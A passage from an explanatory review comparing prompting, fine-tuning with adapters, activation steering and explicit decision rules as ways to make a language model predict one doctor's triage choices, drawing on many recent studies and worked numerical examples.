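Reasons might help with that. If Dr Rao's second ruling came with the note "two small children, and the gap was small", the rule about age would become much less plausible. The P4-DT system had free text to use, while the models in the kidney study did not. But the smokers' ratings helped even without reasons, and none of these studies gave a model the same choices with and without the person's reasons.

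How researchers collect the choices could also matter. The kidney cases had randomly generated attributes, whereas NUS Medicine describes structured scenarios meant to capture how priorities such as longevity, comfort and independence shift with context. An interviewer could ask Dr Rao about the 70-year-old and the 35-year-old instead of waiting for such a case to arrive. That should make a short record more informative. But in the kidney study the models had difficulty using the record, and the random cases do not explain this, because the fitted network learned from the same ones.

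### When words and past choices disagree

The hospital might give a model both a written profile and the rulings, hoping each will fill the other's gaps, but the two can conflict. In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied such conflicts using a game. In each of six rounds, a person could talk with an AI agent, and then both decided whether to cooperate. If both cooperated, each got two points. If only one did, the defector got three points and the cooperator got none, so a player could gain by promising to cooperate and then defecting. Forty-two students each played against five agents. Eight other models then predicted the students' decisions from their earlier decisions, from the conversations, or from both.

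The researchers randomly paired a round in which the student cooperated with one in which the student defected, and measured how often a model gave the first a higher probability of cooperation. Chance is 0.50. A model given only earlier decisions scored 0.80, one given only conversations scored 0.70, and one given both scored 0.79. Earlier decisions alone worked well here, perhaps because the same decision came up every round and a person's last few moves predicted the next one well.

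In rounds where students had announced what they would do, adding the conversation barely changed average accuracy, from 73% to 74%, but it changed which predictions were wrong. Accuracy rose from 76% to 95% when students kept their word and fell from 65% to 17% when they broke it. When the researchers inserted just one sentence in which the student promised to cooperate or defect, the models' predictions matched the real decision 98% of the time if the sentence was true and 8% if it was false.

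Ignoring what people said would also have been a mistake. In 53 rounds, students announced a move they had not yet made in that game. Going by past decisions alone, the models gave them a 13% chance of keeping their word. Adding the conversation raised this to 69%. The students actually kept their word 40% of the time. Showing the models the earlier conversations as well lowered the prediction only to 60%. Zhang and colleagues then added a list that paired what the student had said in each earlier round with what they had done, and the average prediction fell to the actual 40%.

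The effect may be weaker for Dr Rao, because she is giving a sincere account of her priorities rather than making a promise to win points, and because the researchers had switched off the models' reasoning. Still, if age counts for nothing according to her profile but her rulings favour the young, a model could well follow the profile and overlook the rulings. The hospital could use the same remedy and list each ruling beside the choice her stated priorities would have led to, so that the model does not have to find the mismatch itself.

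## The case for fine-tuning on a record of decisions

A model that reads Dr Rao's rulings in its prompt may miss the pattern in them, or pick it up and still answer by its own defaults. Supporters of fine-tuning argue that training deals with both problems. Each training step changes the weights to make her actual choice more probable, so the model can learn a pattern even if nobody has noticed it or written it down. For example, she might favour patients with dependants only when the gap in survival is small, and more strongly for young children than for a partner. Once learned, the tendency no longer depends on text in the prompt that the model might ignore.

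The weak results of prompting support this argument. In the kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues, a small network trained on 20 of a person's choices predicted the rest far better than language models that were only given those choices in their prompts. Models given written profiles still got most of the Supreme Court dissents wrong. But the small network was not a language model, and its input was only a few tidy attributes. A language model fine-tuned on case notes might do much worse.

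### What training does to the weights

Supervised fine-tuning needs a set of inputs, each with the answer the model should give. For the hospital, an input *x* is the description of two patients, and the answer *y* is the letter Dr Rao chose. With *n* rulings, training tries to make this loss as small as possible:

Loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*)

Here *p*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*) is the probability the model gives to her real choice in case *i*. If she chose B and the model gave B a probability of 0.6, the case adds 0.51 to the sum. At 0.9 it adds only 0.11, and at 0.1 it adds 2.30, so confident mistakes add the most. The software calculates how a tiny change in each trainable weight would affect the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats. One pass through all the rulings is an epoch.

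If the answers include Dr Rao's reasons, a 60-token explanation contributes 60 terms to the loss and the decision only one, so the model may learn her phrasing better than her choices. Developers can correct for this by giving the decision more weight.

Preference training takes pairs of answers to the same input and raises the probability of the one the person prefers relative to the other. It adds little when the answer is a single letter, because making "A" more probable already makes "B" less probable. It would be more useful for writing letters to families, because Dr Rao could say which of two drafts is closer to what she would write without having to write one.

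A low loss on the training rulings proves very little, because a model can memorise them.

### How an adapter works

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model would be expensive, and the hospital would have to store a full copy of the model for each doctor. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the most common kind of adapter, reported that the method could cut the number of trainable weights in OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) by a factor of 10,000.

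Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices, which are grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. LoRA freezes such a matrix, *W*, and trains two thin matrices beside it. *BaLoRA* (2026) gives the calculation, which in simpler notation is:

*y* = *Wx* + *BAx*

The matrix *A* reduces the input *x* to a few numbers, and *B* expands them into a correction to the output. The adapter's rank is how many of these numbers there are. *B* starts at zero, so the model behaves as before until training begins. After training, an operator can add *BA* to *W* permanently, which leaves the model as fast as it was, or keep them separate and switch between adapters for different doctors.

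A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. With rank 8, *A* and *B* each have 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 weights, for a total of 65,536, or 1/256 of the original.

But a model contains many such matrices. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) tested adapters with 4.19 million trainable weights per person, 64 times as many as the rank-8 adapter above. An adapter that size is tiny compared with the seven-billion-weight model they used, but it has about 105,000 trainable weights for each of Dr Rao's 40 rulings, which is ample capacity to memorise them all.

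### One person's adapter or one model for many people

People use "fine-tuned" for two different designs. In the private design, developers train a separate adapter on one person's data and use it only for that person. In the shared design, they train one model on the decisions of many people, label each input to show whose decision it is, and then give the model the target person's profile. Because a shared model can learn from thousands of decisions by others how such choices generally go, a good result for one is weak evidence that a private adapter trained only on one person's 40 rulings would work.

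The best-known early example of the private design is a model of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on his works. For each of ten questions, participants tried to tell Dennett's answer from four by the model. Schwitzgebel and colleagues had expected experts on Dennett's work to succeed 80% of the time, but the 25 experts succeeded 51% of the time. Guessing would give 20%. On two questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and ordinary participants did little better than chance.

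The result was impressive for a model of that period, but the test measured how closely the model's answers resembled Dennett's, not whether they followed his judgment. An expert could recognise the real answer by its wording even if the model had taken the same position. Dennett had also published books for decades, while Dr Rao has left 40 short rulings.

Sui and colleagues compared the two designs directly, using Meta's Llama-2-7B on six tasks from LaMP. This benchmark tests whether a model can use someone's history to tag films, sort news articles, predict product ratings or write titles as that person would. The table gives results for three of the six tasks.

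| Method | Film tags, accuracy | News categories, accuracy | Product ratings, average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the task, no personal data | 47.0% | 78.3% | 0.221 |
| Same model with retrieved history in the prompt | 55.2% | 81.7% | 0.216 |
| Private adapter for each person | 61.9% | 80.1% | 0.181 |
| Shared components plus eight numbers per person | 64.5% | 82.2% | 0.152 |

Private adapters beat retrieval on all six tasks except news. This is good evidence for the supporters' claim that training a model on a person's record can achieve more than showing it the record. But the shared design did best on all six tasks.

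That system, LINEUP, has a bank of 32 small shared adapters trained on other people's histories. It uses the target person's history to shortlist some of them, then uses the question to select and weight four. It also fits eight numbers to the person's history, and these numbers control a further correction to the activations. Without that correction, accuracy on film tags fell only from 64.5% to 63.4%. When the researchers also replaced the shortlist with a random one, accuracy fell to 49.7%. So most of the benefit came from choosing well among patterns learned from other people.

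Sui and colleagues also found that private adapters resemble one another. From one group of people's adapters, they identified the 32 directions, out of roughly 4,000, in which the adapters most often changed the model's calculations. Those directions accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in other people's adapters, measured by squared size, whereas 32 random directions would account for less than 1%. Much of each person's data apparently goes toward teaching their adapter what other people's adapters also learn.

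Private adapters barely helped when each person's record held a single item. They sorted 79.3% of news articles correctly, compared with 78.3% for the model without personal data and 80.6% for LINEUP. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) describes another shared system for short records, in which a trained encoder reads a few of a person's interactions and adjusts a common adapter to suit them, so a new user needs no training run.

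Forty rulings would probably support only a modest private adapter for Dr Rao. The hospital could present each case twice, with the patients in opposite order. This would discourage the model from learning that she tends to choose "A", but would add no information about her. The hospital could also train four adapters, each on 30 rulings, and test each on the other ten, so that every ruling is used once for testing. But if she departs from her colleagues in only six of the 40, the adapter has six examples of what makes her different. And where age and gain go together in her file, training cannot separate them any better than a prompt can.

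### Knowing the person or knowing their demographics

A shared model needs some way to tell people apart. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested what kind of information works. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B to predict the rating a particular person gave a short text, using ratings from 2,614 people. They trained one shared model for each of five tasks, such as judging how offensive a Reddit comment was or how polite an email was.

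In one version, the researchers gave the model the rater's age, gender, race and education along with the text. In another, they replaced these details with an arbitrary number, such as "unique identifier 72". The model can't infer anything about the rater from that number before training, but during training it can learn how rater 72 tends to judge.

When the test used new texts rated by people from the training data, demographics improved predictions a little on every task. The identifier improved them much more, and adding demographics to it made no substantial difference. The identifier also helped the models predict the spread of ratings on texts the raters disagreed about, which correspond to the cases where Dr Rao and her colleagues disagree.

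Neither identifiers nor demographics helped noticeably when the test used people who were absent from the training data. Identifiers could not have helped, since the model had never seen those numbers, but demographics should have helped if the model had learned how age or education relates to people's judgments. Orlikowski and colleagues therefore split the raters in the training data by whether their combination of traits was unique. Those with a unique combination got most of the gains from demographics, while those with a common one gained little or nothing, so the model had been using demographics to identify individuals.

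In four of the five tasks, the identifier helped with only about 29 to 35 training ratings per person, which is encouraging for Dr Rao, who has 40 rulings. But part of the gain may come from copying each rater's usual score, as with the smokers' ratings, and that would not help with her choices.

### The Large Behavioral Model

An identifier works only for people in the training data, so adding a doctor means training again. A profile with enough relevant detail might avoid that. *Decoding the Human Factor* (Yellin, Ezra and colleagues, 2026) presents the Large Behavioral Model, which uses psychological test scores as the profile. Volunteers completed questionnaires that yielded 74 trait scores. They also answered questions about dilemmas from a bank of 55, such as colleagues pressing them to bypass a rule. The researchers trained a single adapter for everyone on Llama 3.1 8B, with each person's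 scores in the prompt, using three-quarters of the dilemmas. They tested it on the remaining quarter, where most questions had five possible answers.

When the model was given only a person's "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, training raised Llama's accuracy from 42.5% to 48.0%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from Anthropic, scored 46.3% without this training, too small a difference to show which is better. These figures are inflated because some answers were far more common than others. When each possible answer counts equally, accuracy was 31% for both the trained Llama and Claude and 24% for the untrained Llama, compared with about 20% for guessing.

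More detailed profiles separated the models.

| Traits in the prompt | Large Behavioral Model | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Untrained Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.0% | 46.4% | 42.7% |
| 10 | 56.4% | 46.8% | 42.4% |
| 20 | 62.2% | 46.0% | 42.7% |
| 40 | 61.5% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| 74 | 62.8% | 46.8% | 42.7% |

The clearest argument for fine-tuning comes from Yellin and colleagues, who conclude that prompted models hit a "complexity ceiling" and that only training lets a model use a dense profile. Claude, the prompted model, was told that someone scored high on intolerance of uncertainty but had no examples of how people with such scores answered these questions, whereas the fine-tuned model was trained on many.

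The annotator study suggests another possible explanation. The researchers held out scenarios but report no test on held-out people. If a person's answers to other scenarios were in the training data, a list of 20 exact scores could have helped the fine-tuned model more by identifying that person than by describing what such people are like. Claude could not have used the scores this way because it had no access to anyone's earlier answers. Five exact scores plus age and sex may already identify many people, so this might not explain the whole rise from five traits to 20. A test on new people would help to settle the question. The frontier models' results also seem sensitive to the set-up, since the paper reports both 45.4% and 37.0% for Grok 4 with five traits. The comparison also used models from 2025, which newer ones have since overtaken.

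With a shared model, far fewer numbers would have to be fitted to Dr Rao's 40 rulings. Suppose 200 intensive-care doctors had each decided 40 comparable cases. A model could learn from those 8,000 rulings which trade-offs such doctors make, and Dr Rao's own rulings would only have to show where she stands among them. Fitting eight numbers to her 40 rulings gives five rulings per number, compared with one ruling per 105,000 numbers. But somebody would have to collect the other doctors' decisions, and if she gives weight to something that none of them consider, the shared components will contain no pattern for it.

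### The dispute over the patient predictor

The most developed proposal for a private fine-tuned model is the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4. It grew out of an older idea for a program that would guess an unconscious patient's wishes from surveys of people with similar demographics. Critics objected that such a guess ignores the patient's own values and reasons. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) instead proposed fine-tuning a language model on material from the patient.

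That material could include emails, social media posts, health records, answers to questionnaires and choice experiments, in which people repeatedly trade one consideration against another, much as Dr Rao does in her file. Developers could train for more epochs on medically relevant material than on a shopping history. One version of the proposal combines the two designs by first training a base model on population data and then fine-tuning it on the individual. Earp and colleagues cited the Dennett model as a precedent but acknowledged that it concerned writing and argument, not medical preferences.

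Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the plan fails whatever records the patient has left. She imagines Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. If Alice had messaged a close friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine, the predictor would be unnecessary. Her family would need to see the message itself, with its date and the conversation around it, whereas fine-tuning blends the message into the weights and loses that context, including whether she was joking.

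If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the model will still produce an answer using patterns from other people's text, and may phrase it in her voice. The model is unhelpful in this case, and it may mislead her family, who cannot tell its answer from one based on evidence about her.

Marchegiani considers mixed evidence the most realistic case. In her messages, Alice might have agreed for years with her church's teaching against withdrawing life support, but recently confided a few doubts to a friend. Training favours whatever occurs most often, so the model would probably repeat the old view. Training for extra epochs on important sources would not help, because both views come from private conversations with people close to her.

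She proposes a search tool instead of the predictor. It would find relevant statements in the patient's records and show them word for word, with dates and sources, sorted by whether they favour the treatment. She concedes that this would expose more private information and could leave a family with conflicting quotations and no answer.

Marchegiani also correctly points out that the interview study by Park and colleagues, which the predictor's supporters cite, put transcripts in the prompt rather than fine-tuning on them. Her claim that fine-tuning would almost certainly be less accurate than direct access to the transcript seems too confident. In tests by Sui and colleagues, private adapters usually beat a prompt containing retrieved history, although the tasks were not medical and the prompt contained only part of the history.

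The proponents' fullest reply to their critics appeared in April 2026, a month before Marchegiani's paper, so it answers earlier versions of these objections. Two critics, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, had warned that a fine-tuned model could fall back on the commonest view in its original training data. Earp and colleagues call this a technical problem. Developers choose how many layers to update and for how many epochs, and these choices determine how strongly the new data counts against the old. Only experiments can show how well that works, and the team had not yet completed and tested a detailed prototype. (Starke and Jox had meanwhile helped to build a similar predictor with other machine-learning methods, which reached an accuracy of up to 70.6%.)

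This answers the worry that the base model will outweigh what the patient said. It does not help if the patient said nothing relevant, because further epochs on Alice's holiday emails would only make the model sound more like her. For that case, proponents reply that the predictor should be compared with current practice. Surrogates often guess wrongly, some patients have no surrogate, and even predictions from demographics may be as accurate as a relative's. If accuracy is the aim, an answer based on population patterns could still be useful. But the P4 was supposed to improve on the older program mainly by reflecting the patient's own values, and in this case it would not.

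Earp and colleagues also suggest that the model could generate reasons that people could check. One such reason might be that in June 1990 a patient called John wrote an email saying he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate. A language model can invent such an email, so someone would have to search John's archive for it, which is what Marchegiani wants her search tool to do in the first place.

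Her dilemma is most convincing for emails and posts, where the evidence is usually a statement that a relative can read. It is less convincing for a record of choices. None of Dr Rao's 40 rulings states how many points of survival two small children are worth, so a search tool would have nothing to quote. Some method has to infer the answer from all 40 together. That method need not be a fine-tuned language model, since the small network in the kidney study needed only 20 choices.

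## The case for steering the model's internal activations

Suppose the hospital gives a model Dr Rao's written profile, and the model still favours patients with dependants less often than she does. The hospital can reword the profile, but no wording reliably doubles its effect. With activation steering, the hospital could double the number that sets the strength of the steering. Supporters argue that a model has already learned dispositions such as caution, and that each corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of its activations. Moving the activations along the direction for caution should make the model's answers more cautious, and moving them the opposite way should make the answers less cautious. Steering happens while the model runs, so it requires no retraining and does not rely on the model following an instruction.

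Researchers call this idea the linear representation hypothesis. It is only an approximation, but if it holds well enough, steering needs little data because the operator only has to find a concept the model already represents. Steering vectors are also small. *Painless Activation Steering* (Cui and Chen, 2025) gives a size of under 10 kilobytes per vector for a model with seven billion weights, compared with around 50 megabytes for an adapter, so a hospital could store several vectors for each doctor. Setting the steering strength to zero restores the original model.

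### From contrasting answers to a vector

To build a vector for caution, someone first collects two sets of answers to the same questions, one cautious and one reckless. The model reads each answer, and software records the activations at a chosen layer, often one near the middle. It then averages the activations for each set and subtracts:

*v* = average for cautious answers − average for reckless answers

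Averaging should cancel out whatever varies between questions, such as the topic, and leave what consistently separates caution from recklessness. When the model answers a new question, the software changes the activation at the same layer from *h* to *h*′ = *h* + α*v*.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the cautious answers give (3, 1) and (5, 3), and the reckless ones give (0, 2) and (2, 4). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 3), so *v* = (3, −1). Suppose also that the model's activation is (2, 2) when it chooses between a cautious treatment, A, and a risky one, B. To keep things simple, let the probability of A be 1 / (1 + e^−*d*), where *d* is the first number minus the second.

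| Steering strength α | Steered activation | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (0.5, 2.5) | 12% |
| 0 | (2, 2) | 50% |
| 0.5 | (3.5, 1.5) | 88% |
| 1 | (5, 1) | 98% |

The later layers of a real model do something far more complicated, so the operator has to find a suitable steering strength by trial and error. If the strength is too high, the text becomes incoherent.

Alexander Turner and colleagues steered language models in 2023 by adding vectors to their internal activations. Nina Rimsky and colleagues then developed contrastive activation addition, which averages the differences in activations over many pairs of answers. Newer studies often use it as a baseline.

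### A contrast set for Dr Rao

Cui and Chen's method needs only questions with known answers, not handwritten contrasts. The model first answers the questions without steering. In the version that uses only its mistakes, one set pairs the questions it got wrong with the correct answers, and the other pairs them with the model's wrong answers. The resulting vector points away from the model's typical errors. The software then tries different layers and strengths on separate questions and keeps the best combination.

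For Dr Rao, the correct answer would be her choice. If the model disagreed with her in ten of the 40 cases, those ten would supply the contrasts. The answers should describe the chosen patient instead of giving a letter, or the vector might partly represent "A" or "B". Some of her rulings would also have to be set aside for choosing the steering strength and for the final test, so the vector might be built from only five or six disagreements.

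Cui and Chen tested three models on 18 tasks. Vectors built from the models' own answers raised accuracy by 10.1 percentage points on tests of social bias, 5.2 on moral judgment, and 34.8 on truthfulness and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They did not reliably improve accuracy on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Steering alone was not consistently better than putting ten solved examples in the prompt. But adding a vector when the prompt already contained the examples raised accuracy by about another 3 points on bias, 4 on moral judgment, and 17 on truthfulness and sycophancy.

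Steering also improved a model that had already been fine-tuned on the truthfulness test. But steering the original model worked just as well, so the fine-tuning apparently contributed nothing once the vector was added. This result comes from only one fine-tuned model and one test. The moral judgment tasks, which are the closest to Dr Rao's work, showed the smallest gains, and their answers came from public benchmarks rather than one person's rulings.

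A fixed vector gives every case the same push, but it need not change every decision. If the vector represents concern for dependants, the model would still take survival into account, so a low strength would change only close decisions and a higher one would also change those with a larger gap in survival. In effect, α would set how many points of survival two small children are worth. But Dr Rao also gives no weight to age, and she may care more about young children than about a disabled partner. Each of these preferences would need its own vector and strength, and the vectors may interfere with one another. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites evidence that the directions for the "Big Five" personality traits overlap.

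### Why caution is easier than a whole way of deciding

Researchers can build a steering vector for risk from cautious and reckless answers that differ in little else, which almost anyone can write. They can also build one from direct measurements of the model's attitude to risk, such as the sure payment it treats as equal to a gamble. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025), vectors based on such measurements worked better than vectors from contrasting texts, and changed the model's risky choices, its judgments of risk and how it wrote about risky events.

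The right contrast for Dr Rao's judgment is much less clear, since nobody decides in the opposite way to her. The obvious solution is to compare the model's activations when it is given her profile with its activations when it is given a neutral instruction. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, found a serious problem with vectors of this kind.

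Researchers built one steering vector for Kantian deontology, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and another for act utilitarianism, which judges an act by the welfare it produces. Each vector was the difference between a model's activations when it was told to apply the framework and when it was told only to decide and explain. The researchers then used the vectors to steer three models as they answered moral dilemmas, and another model scored every answer from 0 to 1 on how far it applied each framework.

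Written instructions clearly separated the Kantian and utilitarian frameworks, but the vectors did not. Asking for one framework raised its score and lowered the other's, and the two changes differed by three-quarters of a point to a full point. With the two vectors, each score differed by at most a few hundredths of a point. At the higher of the two main strengths, between a twentieth and a third of the paired answers were identical word for word.

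The reason is that the two vectors point in almost the same direction. Any pair of vectors can be split into a shared part *s* and a specific part *d*:

*v*(Kantian) = *s* + *d*

*v*(utilitarian) = *s* − *d*

If the vectors were (4, 1) and (4, −1), the shared part would be (4, 0) and the specific parts would be (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each specific part would account for 1/17, or about 6%, of its vector's squared length. In the real models, the figure was 5% to 8%. The shared part closely resembled the effect of asking the model to apply some ethical framework without naming one. By contrast, vectors built in the same way for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone had less in common, and each moved the answers towards its own tone.

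A vector for Dr Rao built against a neutral instruction could therefore mostly represent "decide as some particular doctor would", and her colleague's vector would do nearly the same thing. Subtracting the colleague's profile from hers would remove the shared part, but what remains may be weak. In Xu and Sun's experiment, the direction separating the frameworks had about a tenth of the effect of prompting at its natural size. Scaling it up raised this to between a quarter and four-tenths before the quality of the answers dropped too far. The scores measured the reasoning in each answer, not the verdict, so the vectors might have affected decisions without the test detecting it. Still, the result suggests that a single vector would struggle to capture a person's reasons.

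### Imitating a prompt

A prompt also works by changing activations, so researchers can study what a successful prompt does and copy it. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran the same responses through a model with and without an instruction and calculated the difference in activations at each token. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token.

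They therefore let the strength vary:

*h*′ = *h* + α × λ(*h*) × *v*

λ(*h*) = max(0, *w* · *h* + *b*)

Here λ is a small function of the activation that sets how strongly to steer at that token. Where λ is zero, the activation doesn't change. Training adjusts *v*, *w* and *b* until the steered activations resemble the prompted ones, using only responses in which the prompt worked.

The table shows how strongly three models expressed undesirable traits, such as sycophancy, when steered towards them. Another model scored the responses, and the researchers set each steering strength so that the steered text was as coherent as text produced by prompting.

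| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Imitates prompt, constant strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Imitates prompt, varying strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Imitates prompt, constant strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Imitates prompt, varying strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
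| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Steering every layer with varying strength beat prompting on all three models, though only slightly on the two Llamas. Varying the strength helped a great deal when the researchers steered one layer but made little difference when they steered all of them, so most of the improvement came from steering every layer.

The results were mixed for instructions about format, such as answering in a certain number of sections. On the largest of four models, prompting was 85.7% accurate and the best steering method was 71.9% accurate. Combining the two usually worked better than prompting alone, and reached 93.1% on that model.

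If Dr Rao's model follows a profile only some of the time, this method could make it follow the profile more consistently. The hospital would prompt the model with the profile, keep the responses that matched her rulings, and train the steering on those. But sycophancy affects the wording of a whole response, whereas her judgment may affect only one choice between two patients. Heyman and Vandeputte did not test whether their method can learn such a trade-off.

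### Vectors from a person's own history

*Fleet Pilot* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds vectors from individual users' records. Its system, FleetPilot, runs a past request and the user's recorded response through the model twice, first with relevant items from that user's history in the prompt and then with items from other users. Only the history changes between runs, so the difference in activations reflects that change. For each past request, the system stores a pair of these difference vectors, taken from two points within a layer. When a new request arrives, it finds the most similar past requests, averages their vectors and adds the result to the model's activations.

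For Dr Rao, the comparison would be between her other rulings and a colleague's. This could avoid part of the problem that Xu and Sun found, because both prompts contain someone's history, so the general effect of including a history should largely cancel. Any differences in topic and length would not cancel, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that these can also affect the vectors.

The tests of the system used the records of 200 users. Two tasks were to write news headlines and research abstracts, scored by how many words matched the user's real text. The third was to choose the right web function for a user's request.

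| Method | Headlines, word overlap | Abstracts, word overlap | Web functions, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past examples in the prompt, best number for each task | 0.167 | 0.377 | 84.2% |
| Private adapter for each user | 0.178 | 0.385 | 83.9% |
| FleetPilot | 0.182 | 0.399 | 85.7% |

FleetPilot did best on all three, but by small margins. It also keeps retrieved history in the prompt, so the vectors account only for its improvement over the first row.

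FleetPilot's results with short records are more impressive. With about six past items per user, it scored 0.392 on abstracts, higher than private adapters trained on about 59 items (0.383). Ten times as much history raised its score only to 0.397. Forty rulings might therefore be plenty for this kind of steering, or it may be unable to make much use of a longer record. These scores measure how well the output matches the words of an abstract, which is a very different task from deciding who gets a bed.

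### Letting people set the strength

A person could also set the steering strength directly. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025) used contrasting answers written by GPT-4o to build vectors for tastes such as budget versus luxury and touristy versus hipster. In tests on five models, expression of the requested preference rose almost linearly with steering strength, up to a point that differed by model. Beyond that point, the text deteriorated. Steering two preferences at once also worked, with slightly weaker effects at high strengths, but the researchers had picked the two that overlapped least.

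Fourteen people then used four chatbots to plan things like gifts and holidays. One chatbot let users set the steering strength with a slider. Another set it from choices users made beforehand between pairs of answers, a third inferred it from the conversation, and the fourth had no steering. The researchers measured how strongly the preferences in the chatbots' messages correlated with those the participants had reported beforehand.

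| Chatbot | Correlation with the user's stated preference |
|---|---|
| Strength set by comparing answers | 0.59 |
| Slider | 0.46 |
| Strength inferred from conversation | 0.14 |
| No steering | 0.03 |

The last two correlations were not statistically significant. The comparison also somewhat favors steering, because the unsteered chatbot received only what participants typed, not their stated preferences. A fairer test would have put "slightly prefers luxury" in its system prompt.

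Having Dr Rao choose between answers seems a promising way to set the steering strength, because she might find it easier to say which of two rulings is closer to her own than to put a number on her concern for dependants. But this method can go wrong. One participant's comparisons produced a setting of 75% towards "budget", but he then kept asking for more luxurious gifts, including diamond studs.

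### Few tests on real people's decisions

Zhu, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models*, came closest to steering a model towards particular people. They used questionnaires from 300 real people, who had rated how accurately statements about behaviour described them. For each person, they used answers to a 120-item questionnaire to find directions in selected parts of the model, then searched for the best steering strength. They tested the steered model against that person's answers to a 300-item version.

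On Llama 3 8B, the steered model's answers differed from the person's by an average of 0.88 points on a five-point scale. The average difference was 1.19 with few-shot examples and 1.49 with one form of preference training. GPT-4o, a much larger model, also averaged 0.88 with few-shot examples. These results favour steering, but the 300-question test includes the items of the shorter questionnaire, so the method may have already used up to 120 of the test questions. The test also measures whether people agree that statements describe them, which is quite different from choosing between two patients.

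Fan (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, also gave a model descriptions of 100 real people. But the steering vectors came from many volunteers' writing and induced a passing state, such as gratitude or a feeling of lacking control. Similar vectors might help to simulate Dr Rao at the end of a night shift, but they would not supply her priorities. Fan explicitly declines to treat the results as evidence that the model simulates individuals faithfully.

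Other studies steer general characteristics. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) measures decisions, such as how many dollars a model shares, but its vectors represent traits rather than particular people. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 50 behaviours, including public figures. No study appears to have built a vector from one real person's past decisions and tested it on that person's other decisions.

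The hospital would also need access to the model's activations, which most commercial services do not provide. It would therefore probably have to run a model with downloadable weights on computers it controls. Bo and colleagues had to leave out closed models for the same reason. Most of the models in these experiments had fewer than ten billion weights, and it is unclear how well the results apply to much larger ones.

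## The case for keeping the person's decision rule outside the model

Prompting, fine-tuning and steering all leave the final choice to the language model. Supporters of an explicit decision rule think the model should only score each option on the considerations that matter to Dr Rao, and a formula she can read should choose the patient. A language model is good at reading messy case notes, and can find a mention of a disabled partner in the third paragraph of a referral letter. It is much worse at applying the same weights in every case. Some models in the kidney study changed their choice when the same two patients appeared in a different order, and models given a dissenting justice's profile still sided with the Court more often than not.

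### A rule for Dr Rao

Let *S* be how much more the bed would raise patient A's chance of survival than patient B's, written as a fraction, so that ten percentage points is 0.10. Let *D* be how many more dependants A has than B. A simple logistic rule for Dr Rao might be:

Score = 3.0 × *S* + 0.5 × *D* + 0 × (difference in age)

Chance that she picks A = 1 / (1 + e^−score)

Suppose A's survival figure is better than B's by 0.10, and B has one more dependant. The score is then 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20.

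| A's survival advantage | Score | Chance that she picks A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.20 | 45% |
| 0.17 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 73% |

The patients are level at about 0.17, which is 0.5 / 3.0, so one dependant is worth about 17 percentage points of survival. That might surprise Dr Rao, since 3.0 looks much bigger than 0.5, but the two weights are in different units. If 17 points seems too many to her, she can reduce it to 10 by changing 0.5 to 0.3.

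The percentages help predict her choices. To decide on her behalf, the hospital would presumably always give the bed to the patient she is more likely to choose, or ask her when the chances are nearly even. *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making*, a review of research on such systems, recommends leaving near-ties to people.

Dr Rao could set the weights herself, or software could find the weights that make her 40 rulings most probable. Fine-tuning on her choices minimises the same loss, but it adjusts millions of numbers instead of three. The small network in the kidney study suggests that a short record can be enough.

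### Scoring each option and measuring the distance

Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, developed a method called few-shot comparative regression. The target profile is a list of values from 0 to 1, such as 1.0 for care and 0.5 for respect for authority. For each attribute, a language model receives a definition, a question, all the possible responses, and five similar questions with scored responses as examples. It writes a sentence of reasoning about each response and then a score from 0 to 100, which the software rescales to between 0 and 1. The method is "comparative" because the model scores all the responses together. Ordinary code then measures how far each response is from the target:

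Distance = √(sum of (score − target)² over all attributes)

The response with the smallest distance wins. With the target above, a response that scores 0.9 on care and 0.1 on authority has a distance of 0.41. One that scores 0.6 and 0.5 has a distance of 0.40, so it wins.

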